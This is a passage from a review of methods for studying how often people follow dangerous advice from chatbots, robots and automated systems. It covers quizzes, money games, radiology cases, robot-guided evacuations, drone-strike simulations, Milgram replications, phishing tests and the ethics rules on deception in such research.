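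The table also shows that the form of the advice matters. A chatbot that states a wrong dose in one sentence is more like the one-line hint, which persuaded 16% to 19% of students without feedback, than like a model that argues for an answer for up to five minutes. But chatbots usually explain their answers, and users can ask follow-up questions, so the results from the conversation are relevant too.

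### Games for real money

In all these quizzes, people who wanted to do well had every reason to reject the wrong answer. But some dangerous advice is tempting because people want it to be true. For example, someone who has drunk six beers and wants to go home may welcome a chatbot's assurance that they can drive.

Economists use die rolls to study the temptation to lie for money. In *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (Leib, Köbis and colleagues, 2023), participants rolled a die in private and earned more money for reporting a higher number. Before reporting, most read advice that encouraged either honesty or lying, written by either a person or GPT-J, an early open language model. Only some of them knew whether a person or an AI had written their advice. A control group read no advice.

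Nobody can tell which participants lied, but the average report shows how much lying there was. Honest reports average 3.5. If a share *L* of people always report a six and the rest are honest, then

average report = 3.5 + 2.5 × *L*

In a hypothetical example, if the average is 4.0 without advice and 4.5 after advice to lie, then by the formula the share of liars has risen from 20% to 40%. The formula is only approximate, because some people report a two as a four instead of a six.

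Advice to lie increased dishonesty about as much when it came from an AI as when it came from a human, but advice to be honest had no effect. Telling participants whether an AI or a human had written the advice made no difference. The effects may have differed because advice to lie gives people an excuse to do something profitable, while following advice to be honest means giving up money.

In the die game, participants know what they rolled, so they can notice that the advice is wrong. Researchers can therefore use the game to study advice that people can see is wrong and are tempted to follow, but they can learn very little from it about people who take a wrong dose by mistake. A lie in the game only takes a small amount of real money from the researchers' budget, and people might be less willing to lie if doing so would injure someone.

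Another money game suggests that advice can serve as an excuse for selfishness. In *Does AI and Human Advice Mitigate Punishment for Selfish Behavior?* (Leib, Köbis and Soraperra, 2025), people chose between keeping £4 and keeping £2.40 while £1.60 went to a climate charity. Another 633 participants could then pay to reduce the earnings of the people who had made these choices. They spent 5.41 points on average to punish a selfish choice made without advice, 4.34 if advice had encouraged it and 6.12 if the person had ignored advice to be generous. Whether the adviser was a person or an AI made no difference. The experiment does not show how many people follow selfish advice, but someone who expects to be blamed less for following a chatbot has an extra reason to do so.

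The donation experiment also used real money, but it had no right answer. In other money games, people can make honest mistakes, such as wrongly predicting which investment will pay more. Leib and colleagues cite work by Klingbeil and colleagues (2024) as evidence that AI advice can sway financial decisions. Mistakes in such games can cost participants money, unlike in most quizzes, but usually only money that the researchers have given them.

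### Radiologists and recorded cases

Quiz participants usually have no training in the subject. To test whether experts are better at resisting wrong advice, researchers can give them records of real cases, so that a mistake can't affect the patient's treatment. For *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) recruited 101 American radiologists with an average of nearly 14 years' medical experience. Each radiologist diagnosed 20 published cases, using a short description and one or two scans per case.

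A control group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's output in one of three formats: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning. The researchers left the model's mistakes in, and its main diagnosis was wrong in 20% to 35% of cases, depending on the format.

| Format | Radiologists who gave the model's wrong diagnosis |
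|---|---|
| Diagnosis with little or no explanation | 25% to 31% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 30% |
| Ranked list of five | 63% to 80% |

(The ranges compare cases where the explanation itself was correct with cases where it was not.)

These figures have the same weakness as the 79.8% in the puzzle experiment. The radiologists didn't give a diagnosis before seeing the model's, so some may have made the same mistake without it. This is less likely than with the puzzles, because the radiologists typed their diagnoses freely and could have given many different wrong answers.

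The comparison between formats is also shaky. The model was wrong in only five of the 20 cases with the plain format, four with step-by-step reasoning and seven with the list, and these were not all the same cases. Radiologists may have followed the list more often partly because it was wrong about harder cases. In three of the seven cases where the list's first diagnosis was wrong, the correct one was further down.

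Recorded cases preserve prior knowledge better than they preserve the other four features. The radiologists also had a fair chance of noticing an error, since they could compare the diagnosis with the scan. But they had no time limit, no colleagues waiting for a report and no patient who could die. Spitzer and colleagues did not assess how much harm the wrong diagnoses could have caused, and they leave tests in routine care to future research. A wrong diagnosis doesn't always lead to a dangerous treatment, because other doctors may catch it first.

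### Believing false health claims

A health claim that is dangerous to act on can be harmless in a study that only asks whether people believe it. *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find* (McVerry, 2026) describes such an experiment by Maggie Liao and S. Shyam Sundar. The researchers told 477 participants that they were helping to test an AI health assistant. Each participant sent it one question from a prepared set and received false information, such as that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. The participants then rated the information's credibility.

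Participants found the information more credible when the chatbot was more conversational. The researchers also varied whether people could check the answer. Some saw only a small warning icon, some could click a button to check, some had to click it before continuing, and the rest had no way to check. Nearly half of those who had the choice checked the answer. Trust fell only among people who clicked the button.

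Clicks on the button are useful because they measure behaviour and bear directly on the chance that someone notices an error. But people who checked may already have been more doubtful than those who didn't, so the button may not have caused all of the difference between the two groups.

The experiment measures whether people believe the advice, not whether they would follow it. A patient acting on the claim about ginger would have to refuse chemotherapy, probably for several months and against the wishes of their doctor and family. Participants also picked a question from a set instead of asking about their own illness. Someone who has cancer might know far more about the treatment or be far more desperate for an alternative.

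### How the tasks compare with a real dose

None of these tasks can do the participant lasting physical harm, and only Shaw and Nave set out to test time pressure. On the other three features, the tasks differ a great deal:

| Task | Stakes | Prior knowledge | Chance of noticing the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose at home | Serious injury | Usually little | Small, unless the person reads the packet |
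| Reasoning puzzles | None, or payment for right answers | Simple arithmetic | Good |
| Film details | None, or 10 cents a question | A vague memory at most | Very small |
| Two-option science questions | None | Low or high, depending on the experiment | Small to moderate |
| Private die roll | A bonus | Complete | Certain |
| Recorded scans | None for the patient | Years of training | Fair |
| False health claims | None | Varies | Good for absurd claims |

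Of these tasks, the film quiz is the closest match to a patient being advised to take the wrong dose, both in how much people know and in how likely they are to notice the error, although its subject is the most trivial. Reading recorded scans is much closer in subject, but a radiologist knows far more about scans than a patient knows about a tablet. A medical task can therefore be a worse proxy for a patient's decision than the film quiz.

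### A direct test of a proxy task

Researchers rarely check whether a proxy task produces the same results as the task it replaces. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI*, did so for studies of AI explanations. In that field, "proxy task" has a narrower meaning. Researchers often ask people to predict what an AI will decide, assuming that explanations that help people predict the AI will also help them make decisions with it.

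The experiments used 24 photographs of meals. A simulated AI judged whether fat made up more than a certain percentage of the nutrients on each plate, and it was wrong a quarter of the time. It explained its answers either by showing four photographs of similar meals or by listing the main ingredients it had recognised. Everyone who saw explanations saw both types, one in each half of the session.

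In the proxy task, 183 people learned the true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the actual task, another 102 people decided for themselves whether the meal was above the limit. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendations with explanations, 19 saw recommendations without explanations and 18 had no AI.

| | Predicting the AI's answer | Making the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation that more people trusted | Photographs (58%) | Ingredient lists (65%) |
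| Explanation that more people preferred | Photographs (62%) | Ingredient lists (63%) |
| Right answers when the AI was wrong | Photographs 40%, lists 41% | Photographs 63%, lists 48% |

A designer who relied on the proxy task would have expected users to prefer photographs, but in the actual task they preferred lists. The proxy task also showed no difference in accuracy when the AI was wrong, but in the actual task photographs helped people avoid its mistakes. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with nearly the same set-up and got the same main results.

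The trust ratings were misleading even within the actual task. People trusted the AI more when it listed ingredients, but when the AI was wrong, they did worse with those lists. A company that chose the explanation users trusted most would have left them more exposed to the AI's errors.

The researchers think the results differed because the proxy task demanded more attention. People can't predict an AI's answer without studying its explanation, but they can judge a meal while barely looking at it. In the proxy task, participants found the ingredient lists more demanding and liked them less. In the actual task, they may have avoided the effort by accepting the recommendation.

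In a small follow-up study, 11 people did the actual task while thinking aloud. Eight preferred photographs, and the group's preferences resembled those from the proxy task. Having to talk about the explanations probably made them think harder. Researchers who ask people to justify each decision may therefore see less advice-following than would occur at home. Jones and colleagues asked their students for a reason with each final answer, so they may have underestimated how often people follow advice.

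The meal experiments have serious limits as evidence about dangerous advice, though. Even the "actual" task was harmless, because nobody ate anything or changed their diet. The comparison therefore shows that results can change between two harmless tasks, but not how they change when danger is added. It also covers only one pair of explanations, enough to show that a proxy task can mislead but not to estimate how often. The researchers recruited the groups for the two tasks separately and paid them different amounts, which might explain some of the difference.

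The experiments also can't measure how often people follow wrong advice, because many of the wrong answers would have occurred without the AI. People without AI were right only 46% of the time, slightly less often than people who saw a wrong recommendation with an ingredient list.

### From a wrong answer to a dangerous act

Even a perfectly measured rate of following wrong trivia would not tell us how many people would take a harmful dose. Part of the reason is that sensible people demand more certainty when more is at stake. Suppose someone gains *b* if the advice is right and loses *c* if it is wrong. Acting on it is worthwhile only if they think the chance that it is right is greater than

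*c* / (*b* + *c*)

In the film quiz with money, *b* and *c* were both 10 cents, so people should have answered whenever they were more than 50% sure. Those who could consult the AI were 73.5% confident on average, so answering was reasonable given what they believed. If someone considers poisoning 1,000 times as bad as a meal is good, they should eat a mushroom only if they are more than 99.9% sure it is safe. A person who is 73.5% sure would therefore answer the quiz question but not eat the mushroom.

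Researchers also choose quiz questions that make wrong advice hard to resist. The puzzles have tempting wrong answers, and almost nobody remembers the cartoon turtle's colour. In the students' conversations, about 89% switched on questions they were unsure of, but 38% to 48% switched without feedback when they were confident and correct. Most adults are very sure that they shouldn't drink bleach, so a chatbot that recommends it would probably persuade far fewer people than one that gives the wrong colour for the turtle.

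As with vignettes, acting on the advice takes more effort than answering on a screen, which gives people more chances to change their mind.

All these arguments are strongest when people can see the danger. Someone who doesn't realise that a dose is harmful has no reason to demand 99.9% certainty, and may treat the question like one about a film. If the drug is unfamiliar, they also have no memory that would make them wary. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 5% of people would take a harmful dose if they recognised the danger and 60% would take it if they didn't. If 80% of people recognise the danger, 16% take the dose. If only 20% do, 49% take it. The quiz results could be far too high in the first case and roughly right in the second.

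Higher stakes may also reduce reliance on wrong advice without eliminating it. People in the puzzle experiments still relied on wrong advice when they received payment and feedback, and people offered 10 cents per question still lost over 40% of their right answers about films. Nobody can confidently extend these results from a 10-cent payment to a risk of liver damage. To raise the perceived stakes, researchers can simulate a danger, as in the drone strike experiment covered in the next section. The radiologists' results show that expertise doesn't fully protect people either, although they had no patient in front of them.

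Quizzes might even underestimate the danger from chatbots that are usually right. Among students who had seen the model proved right four times, 67% then let it talk them out of a correct answer they had been about 95% sure of. Many people have seen hundreds of a chatbot's answers about recipes, spreadsheets and minor illnesses work. They may be less suspicious of its first dangerous answer than a student who had used the model for half an hour. The students also knew from the consent form that the study involved some deception, and from the instructions that the adviser might be wrong.

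## Simulated danger and actions stopped before harm

Quizzes and other proxy tasks leave out the danger. Researchers can restore some of it by simulating a hazard, for instance by filling a corridor with harmless smoke and setting off the fire alarm. They can also let participants choose an act that really would be harmful and end the trial before it does any damage. Hofling's hospital experiment did both, since the drug was a placebo and an observer stopped each nurse on her way to the patient.

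Both methods let researchers watch what people do when something serious seems to be at stake. But participants who know they are in an experiment may assume nobody will let them come to harm, and so follow advice they would reject elsewhere.

### Robots that lead people out of buildings

The longest series of such experiments is about robots that guide people out of a building in an emergency. A robot that leads people towards a fire is giving them dangerous advice, although a loud "follow me" is more like an order than most chatbot answers.

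For *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), Paul Robinette and colleagues had a robot lead 26 participants to a meeting room. It guided half of them badly. According to the Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?*, the researchers then closed the door and filled the hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When participants opened the door, they saw the smoke and the robot, now with its emergency sign lit. It directed them to an exit at the back of the building instead of a nearby doorway marked with exit signs. All 26 followed its directions, including those it had guided badly earlier.

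This result is less alarming than it sounds, because the robot pointed to a real exit and participants couldn't tell where the fire was. Small follow-up tests, which brought the total to 42 volunteers, gave participants more reason to distrust the robot. GTRI's *In Emergencies Would You Trust a Robot?* (2016) reports that people followed it even after hearing that it had broken down. In the most extreme test, it pointed into a dark room with furniture blocking the doorway. Two of six participants went in, two waited beside the robot until a researcher fetched them, and two left through the front exit. People therefore seem to have followed the robot less often once its advice looked absurd, though six participants are too few to estimate the drop.

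Earlier experiments on computer screens had suggested that people would abandon a robot after one failure. Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2017), in *Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations*, asked online workers to find their way out of a virtual building twice. Before each round, participants chose whether to use a robot guide. In one experiment, they earned a bonus of up to $1 for getting out quickly. In the other, they were told to imagine an emergency in which they would "survive" only if they got out in time.

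| | Bonus | Simulated emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the robot in the first round | 85% | 70% |
| Chose it again after it had guided them well | 25 of 30 | 29 of 30 |
| Chose it again after it had failed | 42 of 60 | 31 of 60 |

After the robot failed, the share of people who said they trusted it fell by 53 percentage points in both experiments. But 70% of them still used it again when only money was at stake, and 52% did so in the simulated emergency on a screen.

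The simulated emergency seems to have made people more careful than the bonus did. But the two experiments also differed in the robot's appearance and the wording of the instructions, so the kind of risk may not explain the whole difference. Wagner and colleagues (2018) conclude in *Modeling the Human Robot Trust Phenomenon* that losing money is often not enough to make participants think about risk. They suggest that researchers rely on monetary losses partly because ethics boards limit the alternatives.

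Everyone followed the faulty robot in the staged fire, while only half did so on a screen. GTRI says the robot may have become an authority figure under the pressure of the emergency. But the online workers also had time to think, because they chose between rounds and had just answered questions about whether they trusted the robot. Participants in the smoky hallway had to decide on the spot, with the robot already pointing. Robinette and colleagues changed too many things at once to show that realism itself made people more obedient.

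Wagner later tested whether other people's behaviour matters. Remote participants in a virtual building followed a robot to a meeting room, and then an emergency began. The robot offered to take them to an exit on the right. Some participants also saw a crowd running to the left. In half of the conditions, one robot led the participant all the way. In the others, several robots stood at fixed points and directed the participant from one to the next.

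| | No crowd | Crowd running the other way |
|---|---|---|
| Robot walks ahead, no earlier mistake | 75% | 45% |
| Robot walks ahead, earlier mistake | 60% | under 12% |
| Robots at fixed points, no earlier mistake | 27% | 2% |
| Robots at fixed points, earlier mistake | 19% | 3% |

When the robot walked ahead, an earlier mistake reduced the share of people who followed it by 15 points without a crowd and by at least 33 points with one. People may forgive a mistake until they see others rejecting the same adviser. Someone who asks a chatbot about a dose at home usually has no crowd to watch, so the no-crowd results are probably the better comparison. Chatbots also tend to give reasons, and *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation* (Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues, 2020) found that a robot's explanations made people more likely to follow it even when the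 crowd went elsewhere.

Physical robots don't always attract followers either. Wagner cites an experiment by another group in which about 12% of evacuees followed the robot's guidance.

### The Merced experiment

In most of these studies, the robot led people to a real exit, though not the obvious one. In a new experiment led by the University of California, Merced, a robot guided people into danger. Nearly three in five participants followed it, even after watching it get lost and admit its mistakes, according to Turlock Journal's *Why people in an experiment followed flawed robots into mortal danger* (2026). The study appeared in *Computers in Human Behavior*, and a Korean news report, *화재 속 로봇 말에 5명 중 3명, 비상구 외면하고 불길속으로 향했다* (Hong, 2026), describes how it worked.

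About 300 students put on virtual reality headsets and entered a detailed copy of a real laboratory. A robot showed them around, took two wrong turns and admitted each mistake. Then a fire or a shooting began. In the fire, participants smelled smoke from a device around their necks and felt warm air from a heater. In the shooting, they heard screams and breaking glass. The robot announced an emergency and told them to follow it, and 59% followed it past a safe exit or hiding place towards the flames or gunfire. The share was 69% for a humanoid robot and 49% for one that did not look human.

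When the robot was switched off, every participant fled to safety or hid. This comparison deals with the problem of the person who would have eaten the mushrooms anyway. Hardly anyone walks towards gunfire without a reason, so nearly all of the 59% who did must have done so because of the robot.

The estimate for the effect of the robot's appearance is less precise. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% confidence interval for the 20-point difference runs from about 9 to 31 points. People who already liked robots were also more likely to follow one into danger. The researchers think that stress narrows people's attention and makes them look for company, which is risky when that company is a robot that makes mistakes.

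A robot can also cause harm by telling people to do nothing. In another of the laboratory's simulations, more than half of participants delayed leaving because the robot told them to stay, according to a UC Merced profile of Colin Holbrook, who runs the laboratory.

### Drone strikes

Holbrook has also studied decisions that would kill someone else. In Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, participants controlled a simulated armed drone. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* (2024) sets out the procedure:

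1. Eight photographs of targets flashed past, each for less than a second, with a symbol marking the target as an enemy or an ally.
2. One of the photographs reappeared without its symbol, and the participant decided whether to fire a missile.
3. A robot agreed or disagreed, at random.
4. The participant had two chances to change the decision.

When the robot disagreed, participants changed their minds about two-thirds of the time, although the researchers had told them it could be wrong. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%, which is no better than chance.

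To make the danger feel real, the researchers first showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the destruction after a drone strike. In interviews and surveys afterwards, participants indicated that they had taken the decisions seriously. Even so, they switched slightly more often than the people in Colombatto and colleagues' quiz about the populations of countries, who switched on 58% of the trials where the advice contradicted them. The tasks are too different for a strict comparison, since a photograph seen for less than a second is hard to remember, but the result gives no sign that imagined deaths made people resist advice.

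The two-thirds figure includes participants who had decided to fire and held back when the robot objected, so it isn't the share of people who would kill on a robot's advice. Sparing an enemy could also lead to deaths in a war, but it is a different mistake from killing a civilian. A study of dangerous advice would need to report switches to firing separately from switches to holding back.

### False fire warnings in the cockpit

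Flight simulators let researchers test experts in the job they are trained for. In *Automation Bias* (1998), Kathleen Mosier, Linda Skitka and colleagues had airline pilots fly a simulated aircraft whose display gave a false warning of an engine fire. The other engine instruments showed nothing wrong. Every pilot who received the warning shut the engine down.

On a questionnaire, the pilots said that a message alone would not be enough to establish that an engine was on fire. They thought it would be safer to reduce the engine's power and watch it than to shut it down. A researcher relying on these answers would have predicted that few pilots would follow the false warning. The gap between the pilots' answers and their behavior is harder to dismiss than the one in Hofling's experiment, because the same people answered the questionnaire and flew the simulator.

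About two-thirds of the pilots also remembered seeing at least one other sign of fire, though there had been none. Someone who takes a wrong dose on a chatbot's advice might likewise remember checking the packet without having done so. Researchers who interview people after an accident therefore can't rely entirely on their accounts of why they followed the advice.

The simulator may have increased the number of pilots who obeyed. Pilots use simulators to practise for emergencies, so they expect engine fires there much more often than on a normal flight. Pilots have also learned which response goes with which warning, so the warning was in practice an instruction to act, although it was not quite advice because it only indicated a fire and left the pilot to work out what to do.

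### Milgram with a virtual victim

Virtual reality also lets researchers study obedience without deceiving anyone about the victim. In 2006, Mel Slater and colleagues published *A Virtual Reprise of the Stanley Milgram Obedience Experiments*, in which 34 participants gave a memory test to a woman they knew was computer-generated. They had to give her an electric shock each time she made a mistake, at increasing voltages, and she protested more and more.

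Of the 23 people who could see and hear her, 17 gave all 20 shocks and six stopped early. The other 11 communicated with her by text, and all gave all 20 shocks. Participants who saw her also showed stronger signs of physical stress, measured through changes in their skin and heartbeat.

The groups were small, so the difference between them could be chance, but it is in the same direction as Milgram's finding that people obeyed less when the victim was closer to them. Virtual reality may therefore be useful for estimating how changes in the situation affect obedience. It is a poor guide to how often people would obey if they believed the victim was real, because people who know that no victim exists have much less reason to stop.

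### Burger's stopping point

In *Replicating Milgram* (2009), Jerry Burger repeated a version of Milgram's experiment in which a human actor pretends to receive shocks and first demands to be let out at 150 volts. Burger stopped each participant who tried to go on after that point, so nobody had to decide whether to give the stronger shocks that had caused Milgram's participants so much distress.

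Milgram's data justified this choice. In his version, 33 of 40 participants continued after the man's first demand, and 26 of those 33 (79%) went all the way to 450 volts. Most people who ignored the first demand also ignored the later ones, so researchers can estimate the final result from what participants do at 150 volts:

share who would finish = share who pass the stopping point × share of those who would then continue to the end

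In Burger's experiment, 28 of 40 participants (70%) tried to continue. If 79% of them would have gone to the end, that is an estimated 55% of all participants (0.70 × 0.79), compared with 65% in Milgram's experiment. The estimate is rough because the 79% comes from 26 of 33 people, which is compatible with a true share from about 62% to 89%. That uncertainty puts the estimate between 44% and 63%, before allowing for chance in Burger's own sample.

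Burger's participants may also have differed from Milgram's, because he excluded people who seemed likely to find the experiment too stressful, including more than a third of those interviewed by clinical psychologists. He also told participants repeatedly that they could leave and keep their $50. These precautions could have changed the share who would have continued, and nobody can check without running the rest of the experiment.

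A study of dangerous doses would have the same problem, but no earlier data to solve it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 30% of participants measure out a harmful dose before the researcher takes the cup away. If 90% of them would have drunk it, 27% of all participants would have poisoned themselves, but if only 40% would have, the total falls to 12%. Researchers could roughly estimate the share who would drink by having people measure out a harmless drink and counting how many change their minds before swallowing it. But people probably hesitate more over medicine than over fruit juice, so this estimate might be too high.

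Burger also tested whether people would stop after seeing someone else refuse. An actor posing as another participant gave the first few shocks and then refused to go on, and the real participant had to take over. Of 30 people, 19 (63%) still tried to continue past 150 volts. One refusal made much less difference than the crowd in Wagner's virtual building, perhaps because the crowd also showed people where else to go.

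### Simulated phishing

A phishing email tries to trick someone into opening a harmful link or giving away a password. Companies and researchers send harmless imitations and record who clicks. The test stops at the click, because the link leads only to a warning or an ordinary web page.

Tom Jagatic and colleagues (2007), in *Social Phishing*, sent phishing emails to students at Indiana University and recorded how many entered their university passwords on a fake page. The share was 72% (349 of 487) when the email seemed to come from a friend and 16% (15 of 94) when it came from a stranger. The study measured both how often people complied and how much the apparent sender affected this, among people who were using their own accounts and had something to lose.

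Click rates in phishing tests depend heavily on the message. In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, Grant Ho and colleagues (2025) sent ten different simulated phishing emails to about 19,500 employees of a Californian health system over eight months. 1.8% clicked on a link to update their email password, while 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. Training made much less difference, reducing the failure rate by less than two percentage points. If responses to chatbot advice vary as much, no single rate will describe how many people follow dangerous advice, and researchers will have to test many different answers.

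People judge a phishing email partly by whether it looks genuine. They can't detect a chatbot's wrong answer that way, because it really does come from the chatbot. But an employer could adapt phishing tests by having its internal assistant recommend a command that would expose confidential files, then blocking the command when someone enters it. This would resemble the screen-lock experiment, except that employees would be doing their usual work, without instructions to obey the chatbot.

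### Do participants just trust the researchers?

Martin Orne and Frederick Evans gave the classic demonstration of this problem in *Social Control in the Psychological Experiment* (1965). They asked people to pick up a venomous snake, take a coin out of acid with their bare hands and throw acid in an assistant's face. Hidden safeguards prevented any injury. Six of the participants were only pretending to be hypnotised, and all six did everything the researchers asked. Participants later said they had felt sure the researchers would not let anyone get hurt, so their behaviour was little evidence of how they would treat acid at home.

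The screen experiments by Robinette and colleagues give similar reason for caution. Of the 31 people who chose the failed robot again in the simulated emergency, 13 gave curiosity as a reason. Few people would follow a faulty robot out of curiosity in a real fire. Counting only the other 18 lowers the share who chose it again from 52% to 30%. Other participants took the emergency seriously, and one wrote, "Burning building, needed to get out".

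Gina Perry and colleagues (2020), in *Credibility and Incredulity in Milgram's Obedience Experiments*, re-analysed what Milgram's participants had said about the shocks. Those who believed the man was in pain were more likely to stop. This supports the objection, though some who obeyed may have claimed afterwards that they had doubted the shocks in order to look better.

Participants who follow the advice only because they trust the researchers inflate the results in the same way as inattentive people who click "yes" to every vignette. If they made up a third of the sample in the Merced experiment, and the rest behaved as they would in real life, the real share who would follow a robot into danger would be about 39% instead of 59%. The effect of the robot's appearance would be larger, however, because 54% would follow the humanoid robot and 24% the other robot, a difference of 30 points instead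 of 20.

However, people also follow harmful instructions when trust in researchers can't be the reason. Hofling's nurses didn't know they were in an experiment, and neither did the students who gave their passwords to a fake website. In *Obedience to Authority with an Authentic Victim* (1972), Charles Sheridan and Richard King had students give real shocks to a puppy they could see. All 13 women and seven of the 13 men continued to the highest level. The students may still have trusted the researchers not to let the puppy die, but they couldn't have thought that nothing was happening to it.

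Everyone in the Merced experiment sought safety once the robot was off, which suggests that they didn't feel completely safe, since they might otherwise have wandered around. But this evidence isn't decisive, because people also run from danger in video games, and some participants may have concluded that the researchers had put the robot there for them to follow.

Comparisons of virtual and physical experiments don't settle the question either, because their results vary. *Validation and Evacuee Modeling of Virtual Robot-guided Emergency Evacuation Experiments* repeated a physical evacuation study in a matching virtual building. Participants were reading an article when a fire alarm sounded, and a robot tried to lead them to a distant, unfamiliar exit. The two versions agreed closely on which exit people chose, how long they took and how much they trusted the robot. *Using virtual reality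 to study pedestrian exit choice behaviour during evacuations* also found similar choices in virtual and physical tests that didn't involve a robot. However, *A quantitative comparison of virtual and physical experimental paradigms* describes a hotel smoke study in which virtual choices matched physical ones in only some scenarios, and Wagner reports mixed results when his laboratory tried to confirm its simulations with physical robots.

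Even perfect agreement between headset studies and staged emergencies would show only that people behave the same way in both. Participants in either setting know that researchers are responsible for them, so both compliance rates could be too high by the same amount. People may also behave alike for different reasons. In interviews for *Examining the Difference in Human Behavior Between Virtual and Real-World Human-Robot Teaming* (2026), participants who worked with a physical robot based their trust on being near it and watching it, while those in the virtual version based theirs on results.

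Researchers could test the objection that participants follow dangerous advice because they trust the researchers to keep them safe. For example, they could tell a random half of participants that a safety officer is watching and will step in if anything goes wrong. If that half follows the advice much more often, trust in the researchers matters a great deal. If both halves follow it equally often, either the objection is weak or everyone already felt completely safe. To distinguish these explanations, the researchers should also ask participants how much danger they thought they were in.

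### Fear and distress

Researchers can make participants less sure that they are safe by making the danger more convincing, but this can frighten them too much. *The impact of security countermeasures on human behavior during active shooter incidents* points out that ordinary drills and laboratory experiments don't arouse enough emotion for people to act as they would in a real emergency. But people who panic in a staged emergency could get hurt, for instance by running down a smoky staircase. Students also talk to each other, so Wagner advises finishing such an experiment within a few days, before word spreads that the fire is fake.

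Virtual reality removes most of the physical danger, since nobody has to run down real stairs, and participants can take the headset off. This is one reason Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, in *Investigating Human-Robot Overtrust During Crises*, built a virtual test environment for life-or-death emergencies. But screams, blood and pictures of dead children can still upset people who know the scene is artificial, as the stress of Slater's participants suggests. In *Studying the Effects of Robot Intervention on School Shooters in Virtual Reality* (2025), participants played the attacker while a robot tried to distract them. Of the 102 who answered a survey afterwards, 75% considered the experience not at all or only slightly dangerous, and the rest rated it higher.

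Phishing tests show that an experiment can distress people without frightening scenes. In December 2020 the web company GoDaddy sent its employees an email promising a $650 holiday bonus. About 500 responded, then learned they had failed a security test and would get no bonus. Employees wanted the offer to be true, which made the test realistic but also hurtful. The company apologised.

To limit distress, Burger screened participants, had a clinical psychologist run the sessions and watch for signs of excessive stress, and told participants within seconds of stopping that nobody had received a shock. But participants who pass a psychological interview and hear several times that they may leave whenever they like have good reason to think the researchers are looking after them. These precautions may therefore also make participants more willing to do as they are told.

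## Deception and debriefing

In most of the experiments described so far, researchers hid something from participants. Milgram's participants thought an actor was receiving electric shocks, and people in the quiz about countries' populations thought other people's answers came from ChatGPT. In research ethics, deception means giving participants false information about the study or the advice, or withholding information they would expect to have. Researchers usually debrief participants afterwards to explain what they did and why, correct false beliefs and relieve distress. In a study of wrong health advice, debriefing also protects participants' safety, because someone who leaves believing a wrong dose is correct could take it at home.

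### Kinds of deception

Researchers can mislead participants about several things, and a study of dangerous advice doesn't need all of them.

| Kind of deception | Example | Does a study of dangerous advice need it? |
|---|---|---|
| False purpose | People in the screen-lock experiment thought they were testing how useful a chatbot was | Seldom, since a vague but true description may do |
| False source | The supposed ChatGPT answers about populations came from people | Only to compare sources that give identical advice |
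| Advice the researcher knows is wrong | A model gave tempting wrong answers to puzzles on hidden instructions | Usually |
| A person posing as the AI | A hidden researcher controlled the robot in the staged fire | Rarely, since a model can follow a script |
| Silence | Students who received fake phishing emails didn't know they were in a study | Yes, about which answer is wrong |

When participants decide whether to follow an answer, they must not know that this particular answer is wrong. Researchers can sometimes manage this without planting wrong answers. Bean and colleagues let people talk to ordinary models, which made mistakes without being told to. But dangerous mistakes may be too rare for this to work. In the British trial by Luettgau and colleagues, just under 1% of participants would have seen a potentially harmful answer if there had been no filter. At that rate, researchers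 would need more than 10,000 participants for 100 of them to see one.

Researchers who wait for the AI to make a mistake on its own still deceive participants, because noticing a wrong dose and saying nothing leaves a participant with the same false belief as planting the wrong dose would.

### What the rules allow

Section 8.07 of the American Psychological Association's (APA) ethics code sets three conditions for deception:

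1. The study's likely scientific, educational or applied value justifies it, and no effective method without deception is feasible.
2. Psychologists don't deceive people about research that they can reasonably expect to cause physical pain or severe emotional distress.
3. They explain the deception as early as they can, preferably when the person finishes taking part and at the latest when data collection ends. Participants may then withdraw their data.

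Section 8.08, on debriefing, requires psychologists to promptly offer participants information about the study and take reasonable steps to correct any misconceptions they know participants have. They may delay debriefing for scientific or humane reasons, but must then take reasonable measures to reduce the risk of harm. If they learn that the study has harmed someone, they must try to limit the harm.

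These rules are too loose for a study of wrong doses. Data collection can last for months, and a participant could take the wrong dose on the first evening. Psychologists also have to correct only the misconceptions they know about, so a researcher who never asks participants what they believe will be required to correct few. The APA is revising the code, and its task force was still presenting a draft in August 2026, according to the APA's *Ethics Committee Presents*.

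In the United States, researchers using the Common Rule's exemption for brief, harmless interventions may deceive participants about the nature or purposes of a study only if they first tell them that they will be unaware of these things or misled about them, and the participants agree (Code of Federal Regulations, 2020). Ethicists call this authorised deception. The wording can be simple. For example, Brown University advises researchers to tell people that some parts of the study won't be explained until it has ended.

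A study may not qualify for the exemption even if participants agree to be misled. The federal advisory committee's guidance (HHS, 2017) compares two studies in which people know that researchers are holding something back. In the study that qualifies, restaurant customers answer a survey after their meal without knowing that the researchers randomly decided whether to suggest a tip. In the other, students use a simulated dating app, and a member of the research team posing as a potential date rejects them. This study doesn't qualify because many students would feel ashamed or humiliated, both when they were rejected and when they learned the truth. A debriefing could have the same effect on someone who has just followed absurd advice from a chatbot.

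Outside the exemption, an ethics board can approve deception by altering the usual consent procedure if the study poses no more than minimal risk and meets the other conditions described earlier. The Code of Federal Regulations (2019) adds that participants should receive further relevant information afterwards whenever appropriate. A board that alters consent rather than waiving it completely must still require researchers to tell people what a reasonable person would want to know before deciding whether to take part. Some universities have a similar rule. The University of Arizona's *Deception and Incomplete Disclosure* (2024) tells researchers not to deceive people about anything that would affect their willingness to participate.

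If participants only click on a number of tablets, most would probably not mind learning later that one answer gave the wrong dose. But any reasonable person who might swallow the tablets would want to know beforehand.

### The case against deception

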